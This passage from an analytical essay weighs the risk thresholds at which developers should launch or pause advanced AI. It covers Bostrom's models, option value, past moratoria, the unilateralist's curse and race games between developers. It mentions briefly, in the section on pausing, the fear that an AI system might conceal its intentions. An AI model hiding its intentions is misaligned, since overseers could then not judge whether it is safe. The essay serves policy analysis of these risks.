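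Bostrom assumes that the value of extra years diminishes slowly, so this makes only a small difference here. His version of γ, which applies to years of life instead of money, is 0.26, a typical value in health economics. If we ignore discounting, doubling someone's remaining years then multiplies the value of those years by 2 to the power of 0.74, or about 1.67. Such a person would accept up to a 40 per cent chance of immediate death to double her remaining life. Health economists estimate these values for ordinary lifespans, and applying them to 1,400 years is highly speculative.

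The most elaborate models divide the wait into two parts, before and after developers have a system ready to launch. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after that point, because researchers can then study the real system and use it in their work. In one set of assumptions, the risk falls at 70 per cent a year for the first few months, at 25 per cent for the next year and much more slowly after that. If the initial risk is 20 per cent and the system is ready now, the best pause is 1.3 years. If the system is five years away and the risk falls by only 5 per cent a year until then, it is better to build it at once and pause for the same 1.3 years, launching 3.7 years earlier than planned.

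Bostrom summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly, then be ready to pause before deploying it widely. The advice depends on the assumed burst of safety progress, which nobody has observed, and on developers being willing to stop once they have a finished system. A developer that expects a rival to launch first may be unwilling to stop.

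### The people behind the average

Forty years is an average, and the best threshold varies with age even if everyone agrees about the risk. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, then under Bostrom's rule someone with 10 years left to live should launch once the risk is below about 48 per cent, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it is about 13 per cent. When the risk is between those figures, launching immediately would benefit the first person at the second's expense. Bostrom says that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch, since they have less to lose or less time to wait. He adds that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would bring the launch forward.

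An average also hides how the deaths are distributed. In a footnote, Bostrom notes that his probability of doom could stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. The first model therefore treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 97 per cent of people, with 1,400-year lives for the rest. Few people would accept the second. But it leaves survivors who could rebuild, so anyone who cares at all about humanity continuing should think the first is worse. Jones admits the same weakness in his own model, which treats the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a one-in-ten chance of extinction. He says that many people instinctively treat the two differently, and that this could justify lower thresholds.

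Bostrom has replied to critics that it would be misleading to take 97 per cent as an acceptable risk. He says the first model shows only that launching raises life expectancy up to that level of risk, and that it leaves out both distribution and the diminishing value of extra years. He also argues that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match. His reply is fair about the first model, and he writes in the paper that his analysis supports no particular policy. But he also writes in the abstract that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", which readers can reasonably take as a claim about what to accept.

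In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström describes the disclaimers as a way to avoid responsibility. He argues that Bostrom must answer for his choice to publish the calculation for existing people now and leave future generations for a later paper, which a catastrophe might prevent him from writing. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile for the sake of future people if the delays make extinction less likely. Future people lose little if superintelligence arrives in 2100 instead of 2030, whereas most people alive today would lose their only chance at it. The two groups' interests conflict much more over waiting than over whether to build superintelligence at all, and a calculation that leaves out one group settles that conflict in favor of the other.

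Häggström's second objection would stand even if only living people counted, because many of them care about more than the length and quality of their own lives and want humanity to continue after them. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their relatives, but he thinks it roughly cancels out, since the old worry about their grandchildren and the young about their grandparents. Concern for people not yet born doesn't cancel out. Häggström suspects that if you asked an average person what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, they would find the question absurd and wouldn't accept even 1 per cent. He cites no survey, but if he is right, the models don't measure what people want.

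Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. A patient chooses whether to have risky surgery, but here a few developers would impose the risk on everyone. He concedes that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he proposes the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A majority vote wouldn't remove the conflict between the old and the young, and it could leave a dying minority without the treatment they wanted. But it would at least let the people who would bear the loss decide, which the company with a 50 per cent threshold failed to do.

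### Much lower limits

People setting a limit for a real project have sometimes chosen one many thousands of times lower. In 1942, physicists on the American atomic bomb project considered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Arthur Compton, who led the project's Metallurgical Laboratory, decided that work should go ahead only if the chance was less than three in a million. If he reasoned by the formula, he valued what the bomb could achieve at no more than about 1/333,000 of what the disaster would destroy. He knew that Germany might build a bomb first, but reportedly said it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

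The evidence for this limit is thin. It comes from a magazine feature that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing Compton, and later accounts of the feature disagree. Horgan writes in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that Compton approved the test after calculating odds of slightly less than one in three million, a ninth of the figure in Nautilus. The physicists probably never thought in such odds, either. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told Horgan it had never occurred to him that the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the calculations had shown this to be "incredibly impossible".

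In an article that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists posted online in 2020, Bethe compared the material around a bomb with the inside of a star, where nuclear reactions are more frequent. Even there, they are so slow that the Sun would need several million years to use up its carbon in reactions with protons. Bethe could rule out the disaster from known physics, so the story is better evidence of the risk Compton thought he could justify, or later said he had thought he could justify, than of the risk he actually took. Nobody has a comparable argument for ruling out a disaster from superintelligence.

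Engineers work to strict limits too. American and European aviation authorities expect any single failure condition that could destroy an airliner to have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. These limits can't be compared directly with a single risk of extinction, because they apply to each hour of flight or year of operation, and the risk adds up. Airliners fly millions of hours a year, and 400 reactors that only just met the benchmark would have a core-damage accident about every 25 years. Plane crashes and reactor accidents are also far smaller disasters than extinction, so it seems odd at first that the limits are so much lower than Bostrom's or Jones's.

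Part of the explanation is that passengers would accept more risk than aviation limits allow, as they did when crashes were far more common. Regulators can insist on one in a billion because manufacturers can meet that limit with backup systems and testing, at a price that still leaves flying worthwhile. For the same reason, Bostrom's threshold falls from 97 per cent to 3 per cent once safety work can halve the risk each year. An AI developer who defends a 10 per cent risk by citing the cures AI might bring therefore also has to show that the same cures couldn't be achieved at a lower risk.

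## Irreversible steps and the value of waiting

The formula B/(B + L) applies when a decision-maker must either launch now or never launch. Usually she can also wait, learn more and then decide. If nobody can undo the launch, waiting can be better than either, and the highest risk at which she should launch today can be far below B/(B + L).

Take again the project with a gain of 10 and a loss of 90, at an 8 per cent risk. Launching today has an expected value of 9.2 − 7.2 = 2, so by the formula it is better than never launching. But suppose a year of testing would reveal for certain whether the technology is safe, and the delay would cut the gain from 10 to 9. If the decision-maker waits, there is a 92 per cent chance that the result is good and she launches, and otherwise she loses nothing. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 0.92 × 9 = 8.28, so she should wait.

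*Option value* is what she gains by keeping the choice open until she knows more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced the idea for land that nobody can restore once it is developed, and Claude Henry published the same result that year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, defines it as the difference in value between waiting with the prospect of learning and waiting without it. In the example, waiting a year is worth 8.28 with tests and 8.28 − 7.2 = 1.08 without them, so the option value is 7.2, the expected loss that the tests avoid. This value doesn't depend on any dislike of risk, since the calculation only averages outcomes.

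Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that option value is never negative but can be smaller than the loss from waiting. At a 1 per cent risk, launching today is worth 9 and waiting is worth 8.91, so launching today is the better choice whether or not it can be reversed.

If D is the cost of the delay and c the share of dangerous technologies that the tests catch, launching today beats waiting when

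p < D/(D + cL).

This has the same form as B/(B + L), but the gain lost by waiting replaces the whole gain, and the avoidable part of the loss replaces the whole loss. In the example, the launch threshold falls from 10 per cent to 1/91, or 1.1 per cent. If the tests catch only half of dangerous technologies, it falls to 2.2 per cent. If they catch none, waiting has no advantage and the threshold stays at 10 per cent. Bostrom's timing results have a similar structure, except that safety work lowers the risk, whereas here tests reveal it.

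The result needs three conditions. The launch has to be irreversible, because otherwise the decision-maker could launch, watch and withdraw. The wait has to be able to end, because an endless wait is the same as a refusal. She also has to learn something while waiting. Economists first proved the result for all-or-nothing choices, and they have disagreed somewhat about how far it extends to choices of scale. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that it holds more widely than economists generally recognise, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

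An onlooker's threshold also falls if she can impose a one-year pause instead of a permanent stop. With an average loss of 10 for each successful attempt, her halt threshold drops from 20 per cent to (1 + 10)/91, or about 12 per cent. This is still roughly ten percentage points above the launch threshold, but it is now eleven times as high instead of twice. Option value therefore greatly strengthens the case for caution with one's own project, but it strengthens the case for intervention less because of the losses from stopping other people.

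### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Economists who apply this reasoning to AI disagree mainly about how society learns. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy that can switch, sector by sector, to a new technology that grows faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster comes, some sectors can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely, so society should adopt the technology first where the possible harm is smallest and extend it to other sectors as confidence grows.

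In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, and if so it arrives after 20 years on average. Half the sectors using the technology would then be unable to stop using it, and each would suffer damage worth one to five times its output. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster partly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows with the technology's capability. Faster growth also means that more of the benefits come in the distant future, where a short delay hardly affects them.

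Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay depends on the assumption that society learns at the same speed however little it uses the technology. In their model, the estimated chance of disaster falls from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent after 20 years without one, even if no sector has adopted the technology. They argue that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, but admit that early use might teach more. Their model also assumes that the technology keeps improving while nobody uses it, so the result supports slow deployment but is poor evidence for a pause in training.

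*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) makes the opposite assumption, that harms appear only when people use the technology, and appear sooner the more they use it. Suppose a technology lasts two periods, and in each period society gains 10 if it is safe and loses 90 if it is harmful. At a 15 per cent risk of harm, the first period has an expected value of −5. But full adoption reveals any harm by the end of that period, so society can then drop a harmful technology or keep a safe one, and the second period is worth 85 per cent of 10, or 8.5. Ignoring discounting, the total is 3.5, so society should adopt at once. The highest risk at which adoption is worthwhile rises from 10 per cent without this learning to about 18 per cent with it.

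That calculation assumes society can abandon the technology. If it can't, the best course in Gans's model is often partial adoption, and the chance to learn makes optimists adopt less and pessimists adopt more. With the same figures and an 8 per cent risk, society would adopt fully if it couldn't learn, but if it can, it should adopt only about 64 per cent to limit its irreversible exposure. At an 11 per cent risk, it would refuse if it couldn't learn, but should otherwise adopt about 45 per cent to find out more about the risk. If learning happens in a laboratory instead, the reason to hurry disappears, and an optimist facing an irreversible choice should still slow down.

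Which kind of learning applies is a factual question, and the answer varies by harm. Fisher and Hanemann made this point about land decades earlier. An oil company has to drill to find out whether the seabed holds oil, but biologists can study the medicinal value of wild plants without clearing the forest. Even where development is the only way to learn, a small amount may be enough, such as a single exploratory well.

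Schools probably can't discover what chatbots do to learning unless some pupils use them. Gans's mechanism, in which a first period of use informs later decisions, fails for human extinction because nobody would be left to act on what was learned. He sets that danger aside and writes about jobs, misinformation and cybersecurity. Limited use of weaker systems could still help people anticipate what stronger ones will do, but only if the two fail in similar ways.

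Even when people learn about a technology's harms by using it, they may learn too late. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, society can change a technology easily but doesn't know what needs changing. By the time the harms are clear, businesses, habits and other technologies depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. Lead in petrol was one of his cases, since carmakers had designed engines for leaded fuel. He recommended choosing technologies that are easy to correct later, which amounts to giving up some benefit now in exchange for option value.

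A speed limit is a compromise between learning by using a technology and learning by waiting. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model both kinds of learning and ask what a regulator should do when the company knows more than the regulator and cares less about the harm. Their answer is to cap how far the company may scale up in each period, and to raise the cap as reassuring evidence comes in. Of the policies they consider, this one gives the best guaranteed result across everything the company might know or want, and the regulator has no reason to go back on it later. But the model assumes that scaling up is always irreversible and that the regulator can always enforce the cap.

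### Can a pause end safely?

Supporters of a pause tend to treat it as the reversible choice. Critics reply that a pause may make restarting more dangerous, or that it may never end.

The first reply is that computer chips would keep improving during a pause. Most pause proposals restrict the training of AI models but not chip-making, since the same chips are used for games, science and business. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years. If that continued, a dollar would buy 16 times as much by the end of a ten-year pause. Developers could then train far larger models straight away, and capabilities would jump instead of rising in steps. Critics call this stored-up potential a *hardware overhang*. They fear the jump because engineers usually make a technology safe by fixing small failures in one version before building the next.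 They concede that lifting the pause gradually would help, but argue that the computing power available to developers would still grow faster than if they had never stopped.

The size of the overhang depends heavily on the length of the pause. At that rate of improvement, chips would become only about 15 per cent better value in six months. The overhang would be larger if companies also kept buying chips, which they might do to serve their existing customers.

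An overhang can make waiting worth less than launching now. Suppose the risk is 5 per cent and a year of tests would detect all of it, but the jump afterwards adds a new 5 per cent risk that the tests can't detect. Waiting is then worth about 3.8, and launching now is worth 5. Critics also doubt that safety researchers would learn much during a pause, because they would be testing their ideas on old models. This is the same problem as in Gans's model, applied to safety research.

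Critics who expect a pause to become permanent argue partly that it would be hard to end. If developers have to prove that a system is safe, and the main fear is that it might conceal its intentions, they may not succeed for decades. The overhang also grows with every year of delay, which makes governments more nervous about lifting the restriction.

Permanence is a weaker objection than the overhang. In the original example, with perfect tests, an even chance that the pause never ends raises the launch threshold from 1.1 to 5.8 per cent. If the pause is certain never to end, the threshold is 10 per cent, which is again B/(B + L). The possibility of permanence can therefore eliminate the option value, but by itself it can't justify launching at a risk that would be too high if no pause were available.

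### What became of earlier moratoria

Those who predict a permanent pause sort past moratoria into two groups, though the histories are messier than that. The first group contains the moratoria on recombinant DNA (joining genetic material from different organisms) and on gain-of-function research (experiments that can make a virus more dangerous), which scientists or governments soon lifted. The second contains those on atmospheric nuclear tests, human cloning and editing the human germline, which became lasting bans.

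Recombinant DNA research is a good example of the value of waiting. In July 1974 a group of American scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to put off certain experiments. At the Asilomar conference in February 1975, scientists agreed that most of the work could go ahead under safety precautions. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them later, as the feared harms did not appear. The scientists who stopped the work also wanted to do it, so they had a strong reason to find a way to restart.

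The US government stopped funding certain gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses in October 2014. The pause lasted more than three years, until December 2017, when the government began reviewing such experiments case by case. In May 2025 an executive order again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials wrote a new policy.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, but the moratorium broke down in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. The following month it set off the largest bomb in history. A ban on atmospheric tests came only with a separate treaty in 1963, which was easier to accept because it allowed underground testing to continue. France and China did not sign, and China tested in the atmosphere until 1980. This case is as much a reason to worry that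 a pause on AI would break down as that it would last.

Germline editing, which changes genes that children inherit, is better evidence that restrictions can become permanent. No worldwide moratorium exists, although prominent scientists called for one in 2019, after He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins in China. Many countries have had their own bans for much longer. In the United States, Congress barred the FDA in late 2015 from considering applications for trials that would involve edited embryos. The bar is part of an annual spending law, so it expires unless Congress renews it, which it has done year after year. An expiry date therefore does little to ensure that a restriction will end if nobody powerful wants it to.

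Many powerful people would want a pause on AI to end, which makes it less like the case of germline editing. But Germany's nuclear industry was powerful too. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the German government ordered a three-month moratorium that affected its oldest reactors. A law to phase out nuclear power followed within months, and the last reactors closed in 2023. Germany had already legislated for a phase-out in 2002, so the moratorium mostly revived an old policy. Half a dozen hand-picked cases can't give us a probability for AI, but they suggest that restrictions last when few people want the activity back, or when opposition to it was already strong.

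### Using the chips and setting an end date

A pause could cover chip production as well as training. That would shrink the overhang, but it would also harm every other user of the chips and probably make the pause much harder to agree on. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes an alternative in which a laboratory's computing power quadruples in a year. A laboratory that starts a year late can therefore follow its original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety research. The overhang then causes a jump only if the rule governing the restart lets the laboratory use all of it on capabilities, so that rule matters as much as the pause.

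Gan also tests a fixed deadline. He assumes that development at full speed would take 18 months and carry a 75 per cent chance of humanity losing control of AI. In his model, a regulator caps the monthly risk at about 1 per cent, and no milestone may arrive more than 12 months late, in case a rival catches up. Development can therefore last at most 30 months, and by the end safety research must have cut the danger by a factor of 57. That takes at least 17 months if all computing power is devoted to safety research and the research is as productive as he assumes. If it is less than 57 per cent as productive, no policy can meet both the risk cap and the deadline. A fixed deadline prevents a permanent pause, but it means the regulator can no longer promise to wait until the danger is under control.

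If research is productive enough for Gan's policy to meet both limits, the chance of catastrophe falls to about 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have got from AI services over five years. These figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements, and a different estimate of the original danger would change them all. Gan also separates the danger of building stronger models, which a pause removes while it lasts, from the danger of running existing ones, which continues.

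### When stopping is the irreversible step

When a launch would permanently close off choices that a pause would leave open, there is reason to demand strong evidence of safety before launching and to accept weaker evidence of danger for pausing. For example, a developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't recall the copies. Research can also be irreversible. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) treats it that way because "once we have learnt to build bombs, we will always know how to". If so, halting a project before the discovery preserves a choice that halting it afterwards can't restore. Even then, the case for pausing depends on learning enough in the meantime to justify the delay and the burden of enforcement.

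The argument reverses when a launch is easy to withdraw and a stop is hard to lift. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy can also be irreversible, for example when it forces companies to buy equipment that has no other use. Halting an AI project might break up a research team or give a lasting lead to a rival that ignores the halt. Suppose a company offers a model only through its own servers, and the model's possible harms are limited and can be discovered only through use. A permanent ban would then destroy more option value than a launch, so whoever proposes the ban should need stronger evidence than the company needs to begin a small trial.

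## Many deciders: when one can launch and all must agree to stop

The projects discussed so far have each had one owner, but often several people or organisations could each go ahead with the same project, and it happens if any one of them approves. In the 1850s, many people could have released European rabbits in Australia. Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who wanted something to hunt, released some in 1859, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

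*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses his rabbits as an example of the *unilateralist's curse*. When any one of several well-meaning actors can take a harmful step alone, the step will be taken too often. This can happen without anyone being reckless, because every estimate of a project's value contains some error and the most over-optimistic actor decides for everybody. Similarly, the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

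Suppose five actors consider a project whose true value is −1. Each estimates the value independently, with a random error whose standard deviation is 1, so about two thirds of estimates fall between −2 and 0. An actor launches if her own estimate is above zero, which has a 16 per cent chance of happening. The chance that all five estimates are below zero is 0.84⁵, or 42 per cent, so there is a 58 per cent chance that somebody launches. The table compares this rule with other ways of deciding, and adds a good project worth +1.

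| Who decides | Bad project (−1) goes ahead | Good project (+1) doesn't go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One actor alone | 16% | 16% |
| Any of the five can launch | 58% | 0.01% |
| A majority of the five | 3% | 3% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 58% |

With a gain of 10 and a loss of 90, every actor has a launch threshold of 10 per cent. If the values −1 and +1 stand for projects with risks of 15 and 5 per cent, a typical estimate is wrong by about five percentage points. A group in which anyone can launch then behaves like a single actor with a threshold of about 16 per cent, although none of its members would knowingly accept more than 10. Bostrom and his co-authors imagine twenty nations that could each cool the planet by spraying sulphates into the atmosphere. With the same errors, those twenty would behave like a single actor with a threshold of 19 per cent.

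The last row of the table shows the opposite case, in which any one actor can veto or sabotage a project. The group then behaves as if its threshold were about 4 per cent, and it loses a good project 58 per cent of the time. In the United Nations Security Council, each of the five permanent members can block a resolution that the other four support. Some vetoes serve national interests, but Bostrom and colleagues suggest that others reflect honest disagreement about the common good.

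The unilateralist's curse is therefore a reason for caution about any step one actor can take alone, whether that step launches a technology or halts it. If a pause on AI needs every developer's consent, any one of them can block it by refusing to join. A worthwhile pause among five developers could fail 58 per cent of the time, even if all five cared only about humanity.

### How to correct for being the optimist

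The simplest remedy is to share evidence. If the five actors averaged their estimates and acted on the result, they would launch the bad project only about 1 per cent of the time. But they may not know who the others are, the evidence may be dangerous to spread, and people often still disagree after seeing all of it.

An actor who can't consult anyone can still correct her own estimate. Her decision to launch makes a difference only if nobody else would have launched, so she should ask what the project is probably worth if hers is the most optimistic estimate. In one example, Bostrom and his co-authors assume that the true values of projects also vary, around an average of zero with a standard deviation of 1. With two actors, each should then launch only if her estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. If all four follow this rule, the chance that a project worth −1 goes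 ahead falls from 50 to 9 per cent, while a project worth +1 still goes ahead 94 per cent of the time.

On the scale of risks used above, each of four developers with a 10 per cent threshold should launch only if her own estimate is below 5 per cent. If any of the four could instead veto the project, each should do so only if her estimate is above 15 per cent. The same person, with the same gains and losses, therefore has good reason to use one threshold for launching and another for vetoing.

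That gap does not justify a developer in demanding strong evidence before she joins a pause. If a pause needs everyone's consent, hers matters only when all the others have agreed, and their agreement is evidence of danger. She should join once her own estimate passes 5 per cent.

Actors can also keep their own opinions but let the group decide what to do. They might follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or act only if they think a majority would approve. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, removes the bias towards launching.

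Who votes matters a great deal. A vote among those able to launch excludes people who never developed the ability because they thought the project was dangerous, which tilts the result towards approval. It also excludes millions of people the project might harm. Bostrom and his co-authors raise both problems but don't settle them, and both would affect a vote among AI developers.

### When the lone dissenter is right

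If people had always deferred to the majority, the world might have been worse off. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a post on an online forum, adds the examples of Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped slaves escape. The post argues that societies already punish dissenters in many ways, so another rule favouring conformity would mainly slow progress.

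Bostrom and his co-authors accept that past unilateral action may have done more good than harm. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that the curse may have usefully offset an excessive respect for authority. This reply is consistent with the theory but makes it harder to apply, because an actor must also judge how strongly other pressures already hold people back. The size of the possible loss is a better guide. Little would have been lost if Semmelweis had been wrong, because doctors would only have washed their hands unnecessarily.

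Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that institutions often deal with the curse without anyone thinking about it. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on even if she suspects side effects, because later stages of testing exist to find them. He thinks individuals need to correct for the curse mainly when a disaster would be rare but extreme, when regulation is weak, or when a technology is new. In his view, future AI met all three conditions.

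The calculation also assumes that the actors' errors are independent, but AI developers read the same research and hire from the same small pool of people. If half the variance of each error comes from a shared source, the chance that at least one of the five launches the bad project falls from 58 to 41 per cent, while the chance that a majority wrongly approves it rises from 3 to 11 per cent. Shared errors therefore reduce both the curse and the protection that a majority vote offers against it. A commenter on the forum post recommends that people form their opinions separately but act jointly, which would preserve some of the independence that makes a vote useful.

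### When the deciders are rivals

In the cases so far, everyone has wanted the same thing. But developers and governments also compete, and many people describe AI as an arms race that is too risky for anyone to leave. Grace tests that description with three simple two-player games.

In the arms race, building costs 1, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has, which is worth 10. In the suicide race, each player loses 10 if anyone builds. The last game has a 50 per cent chance of doom if anyone builds, and otherwise works like the arms race. The table gives one player's average result.

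| | Arms race | Suicide race | 50% chance of doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| You build alone | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only your rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

Whatever its rival does, each side does better to build in the arms race and not to build in the suicide race. At a 50 per cent chance of doom, each side does best to copy its rival. If the rival builds, building is better than being the only one to abstain (a payoff of −6 against −10), but if the rival abstains, abstaining is better than building alone (0 against −1).

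With Grace's payoffs, if your rival abstains, you do better by building only when the chance of doom is below 45 per cent. If your rival builds, that threshold doubles to 90 per cent. Between the two, each player's decision depends on whether they trust the other not to build, and both would be better off if neither built.

A more detailed model has the same pattern. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) considers two states that either race to superintelligence, at a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause to make it safe. If the states are evenly matched and the winner takes everything, the paper's formulas imply that a state should pause alongside a pausing rival once catastrophe is more than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the rival is racing, catastrophe must be more than 8.9 times as bad before the state should pause. Between these thresholds,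 each state does best to pause if the other pauses and race if the other races.

A leading state has more room for restraint. If its lead gives it an 88 per cent chance of winning when both states make the same choice, it should pause even against a racing rival once the ratio passes 1.4. The state behind would still race against a pausing leader until the ratio reached 3.6. These thresholds are sensitive to the model's technological uncertainty. Doubling it cuts the thresholds for evenly matched states from 1.6 to 0.8 and from 8.9 to 2.2. The paper is also an unreviewed preprint, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

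Even when the risk is low, racing may be the wrong response to a rival who races. Grace gives an example in which AI built without safety work has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and another 7 per cent chance of locking the world into something mediocre. Your rival spends nothing on safety and has somewhat worse values than you. If you also spend nothing on safety, you have an even chance of winning. If you spend everything on it, you are certain to lose, but your rival gets half the benefit of your safety work.

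In Grace's model, you should still spend everything on safety. If the danger falls in proportion to safety work, your effort roughly halves the 7 per cent risk of doom and improves the odds of a very good outcome. Those gains are worth more than a chance to win with an unsafe system. The result depends on the rival using your safety work. Grace says her models "probably aren't very good", but they are enough to show that a race with a careless rival doesn't automatically justify speed.

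### More teams and more information

More competitors usually make a race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model teams whose capabilities vary at random and who can gain speed by giving up safety. The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety level, builds the first AI. The probability of avoiding disaster equals that team's safety level.

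The risk depends on how much the teams dislike losing to one another, called *enmity* in the model. A team with full enmity considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, while a team with half enmity values it half as much as its own success. The table applies the model's formulas to a case in which a team gains as much from cutting safety completely as from the largest possible advantage in capability.

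| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Full | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | Full | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | Half | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | Half | 60% | 67% |

Knowing more makes the race more dangerous in this model because a leader who sees a rival close behind will give up safety to stay ahead. A leader who knows it is far ahead can be more careful, but here that doesn't offset the danger of close races. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* also finds two opposing effects, so more openness between rivals could raise or lower the risk.

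Adding teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill affects who wins much more than cutting corners on safety does. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

### "Others will build it anyway"

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* sums up a common defence of AI development as "if we don't build it, then they will". Suppose a developer gets the whole gain B if she launches successfully and nothing if her rival does, but suffers the loss L whoever causes the disaster. The rival's system is as risky as hers, and her launch would prevent his. If r is the probability that he launches when she doesn't, her restraint prevents only a share (1 − r) of the expected loss, so her launch threshold becomes

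B/(B + (1 − r)L).

| Chance that the rival launches if she doesn't (r) | Launch threshold, gain 10 and loss 90 | Launch threshold, gain 10 and loss 990 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 18% | 2% |
| 90% | 53% | 9% |
| 99% | 92% | 50% |
| 100% | any risk short of certain disaster | any risk short of certain disaster |

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) analyses the case in the last row. If disaster is equally likely whoever launches, and the rival will certainly launch, the size of the disaster doesn't affect the decision, so Tan concludes that even a vast possible catastrophe won't deter either side. Both may then race, although each expects to be worse off than if nobody had launched.

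This holds only if the rival's launch is certain. If the rival is 99 per cent likely to launch, making the loss 11 times as large still reduces the threshold from 92 to 50 per cent. Abraham, Kavner and Moon find in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that mutual restraint can be stable if the loss from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan says the results differ because their players can still choose whether to race, whereas his are already racing.

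The argument also depends on the developer caring who wins. If she would be just as pleased by her rival's success, then by holding back she gives up only a share (1 − r) of the expected gain and prevents only the same share of the loss. The two effects cancel out, so her threshold stays at 10 per cent however likely the rival is to launch.

But the same belief does raise the halt threshold for an equally impartial onlooker, because stopping one developer achieves little if another takes over. Suppose the gain is 10, the loss is 90 and each successful stop costs 10 on average. An even chance that a rival takes over then raises her halt threshold from 20 to 30 per cent. If that chance is 90 per cent, trying to stop one developer isn't worthwhile at any level of risk. She can therefore reasonably decline to stop a launch that she would have no good reason to make herself.

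An impartial developer has a better argument for launching if she thinks her rival is more dangerous. If he is certain to launch at a 30 per cent risk unless she launches first, she should launch at any risk below 30 per cent, which is three times her usual threshold. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium" and finds the same reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, who can't all be the safest developer. The curse applies here too, because the developer who most overestimates her own safety will be the keenest to launch. Each developer should therefore discount her confidence in her own precautions.

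Launching first also helps only if it stops the rival. Roussel and colleagues admit that the loser of a race might carry on and build its own superintelligence. If both sides launch, and her system's 20 per cent risk is independent of the rival's 30 per cent, the total risk is 44 per cent. Her launch, which was meant to reduce the risk, has then raised it by 14 points.

The rival's decision sometimes depends on hers. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up, provided that the state is weak or the rivalry is moderate. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team without rivals has no reason to give up any safety. When a second team joins at full enmity, the risk rises to at least 50 per cent in the case shown in the table. A developer who joins because somebody else is building may therefore create the race she gives as her reason.

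Merging the teams would remove the competition. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes developers who wish, "or claim to wish", to slow down but fear that others would overtake them, and considers a single global project as a remedy. Such a project would need a level of cooperation between states that may be unprecedented, and it could become more powerful than any single state.

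Proposing a pause that binds every developer is a simpler way to test whether they would launch only because others would. Suppose a developer would accept a 10 per cent risk of disaster if she were deciding alone, but launches at 50 per cent because her rivals would launch anyway. A reliable pause for everyone removes that reason, so she should support it whenever the risk exceeds 10 per cent plus an allowance for the burden of enforcement. If she still asks for proof that disaster is likely before supporting the pause, her rivals can't be the reason.

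## Who has to prove what: burdens of proof for new technologies

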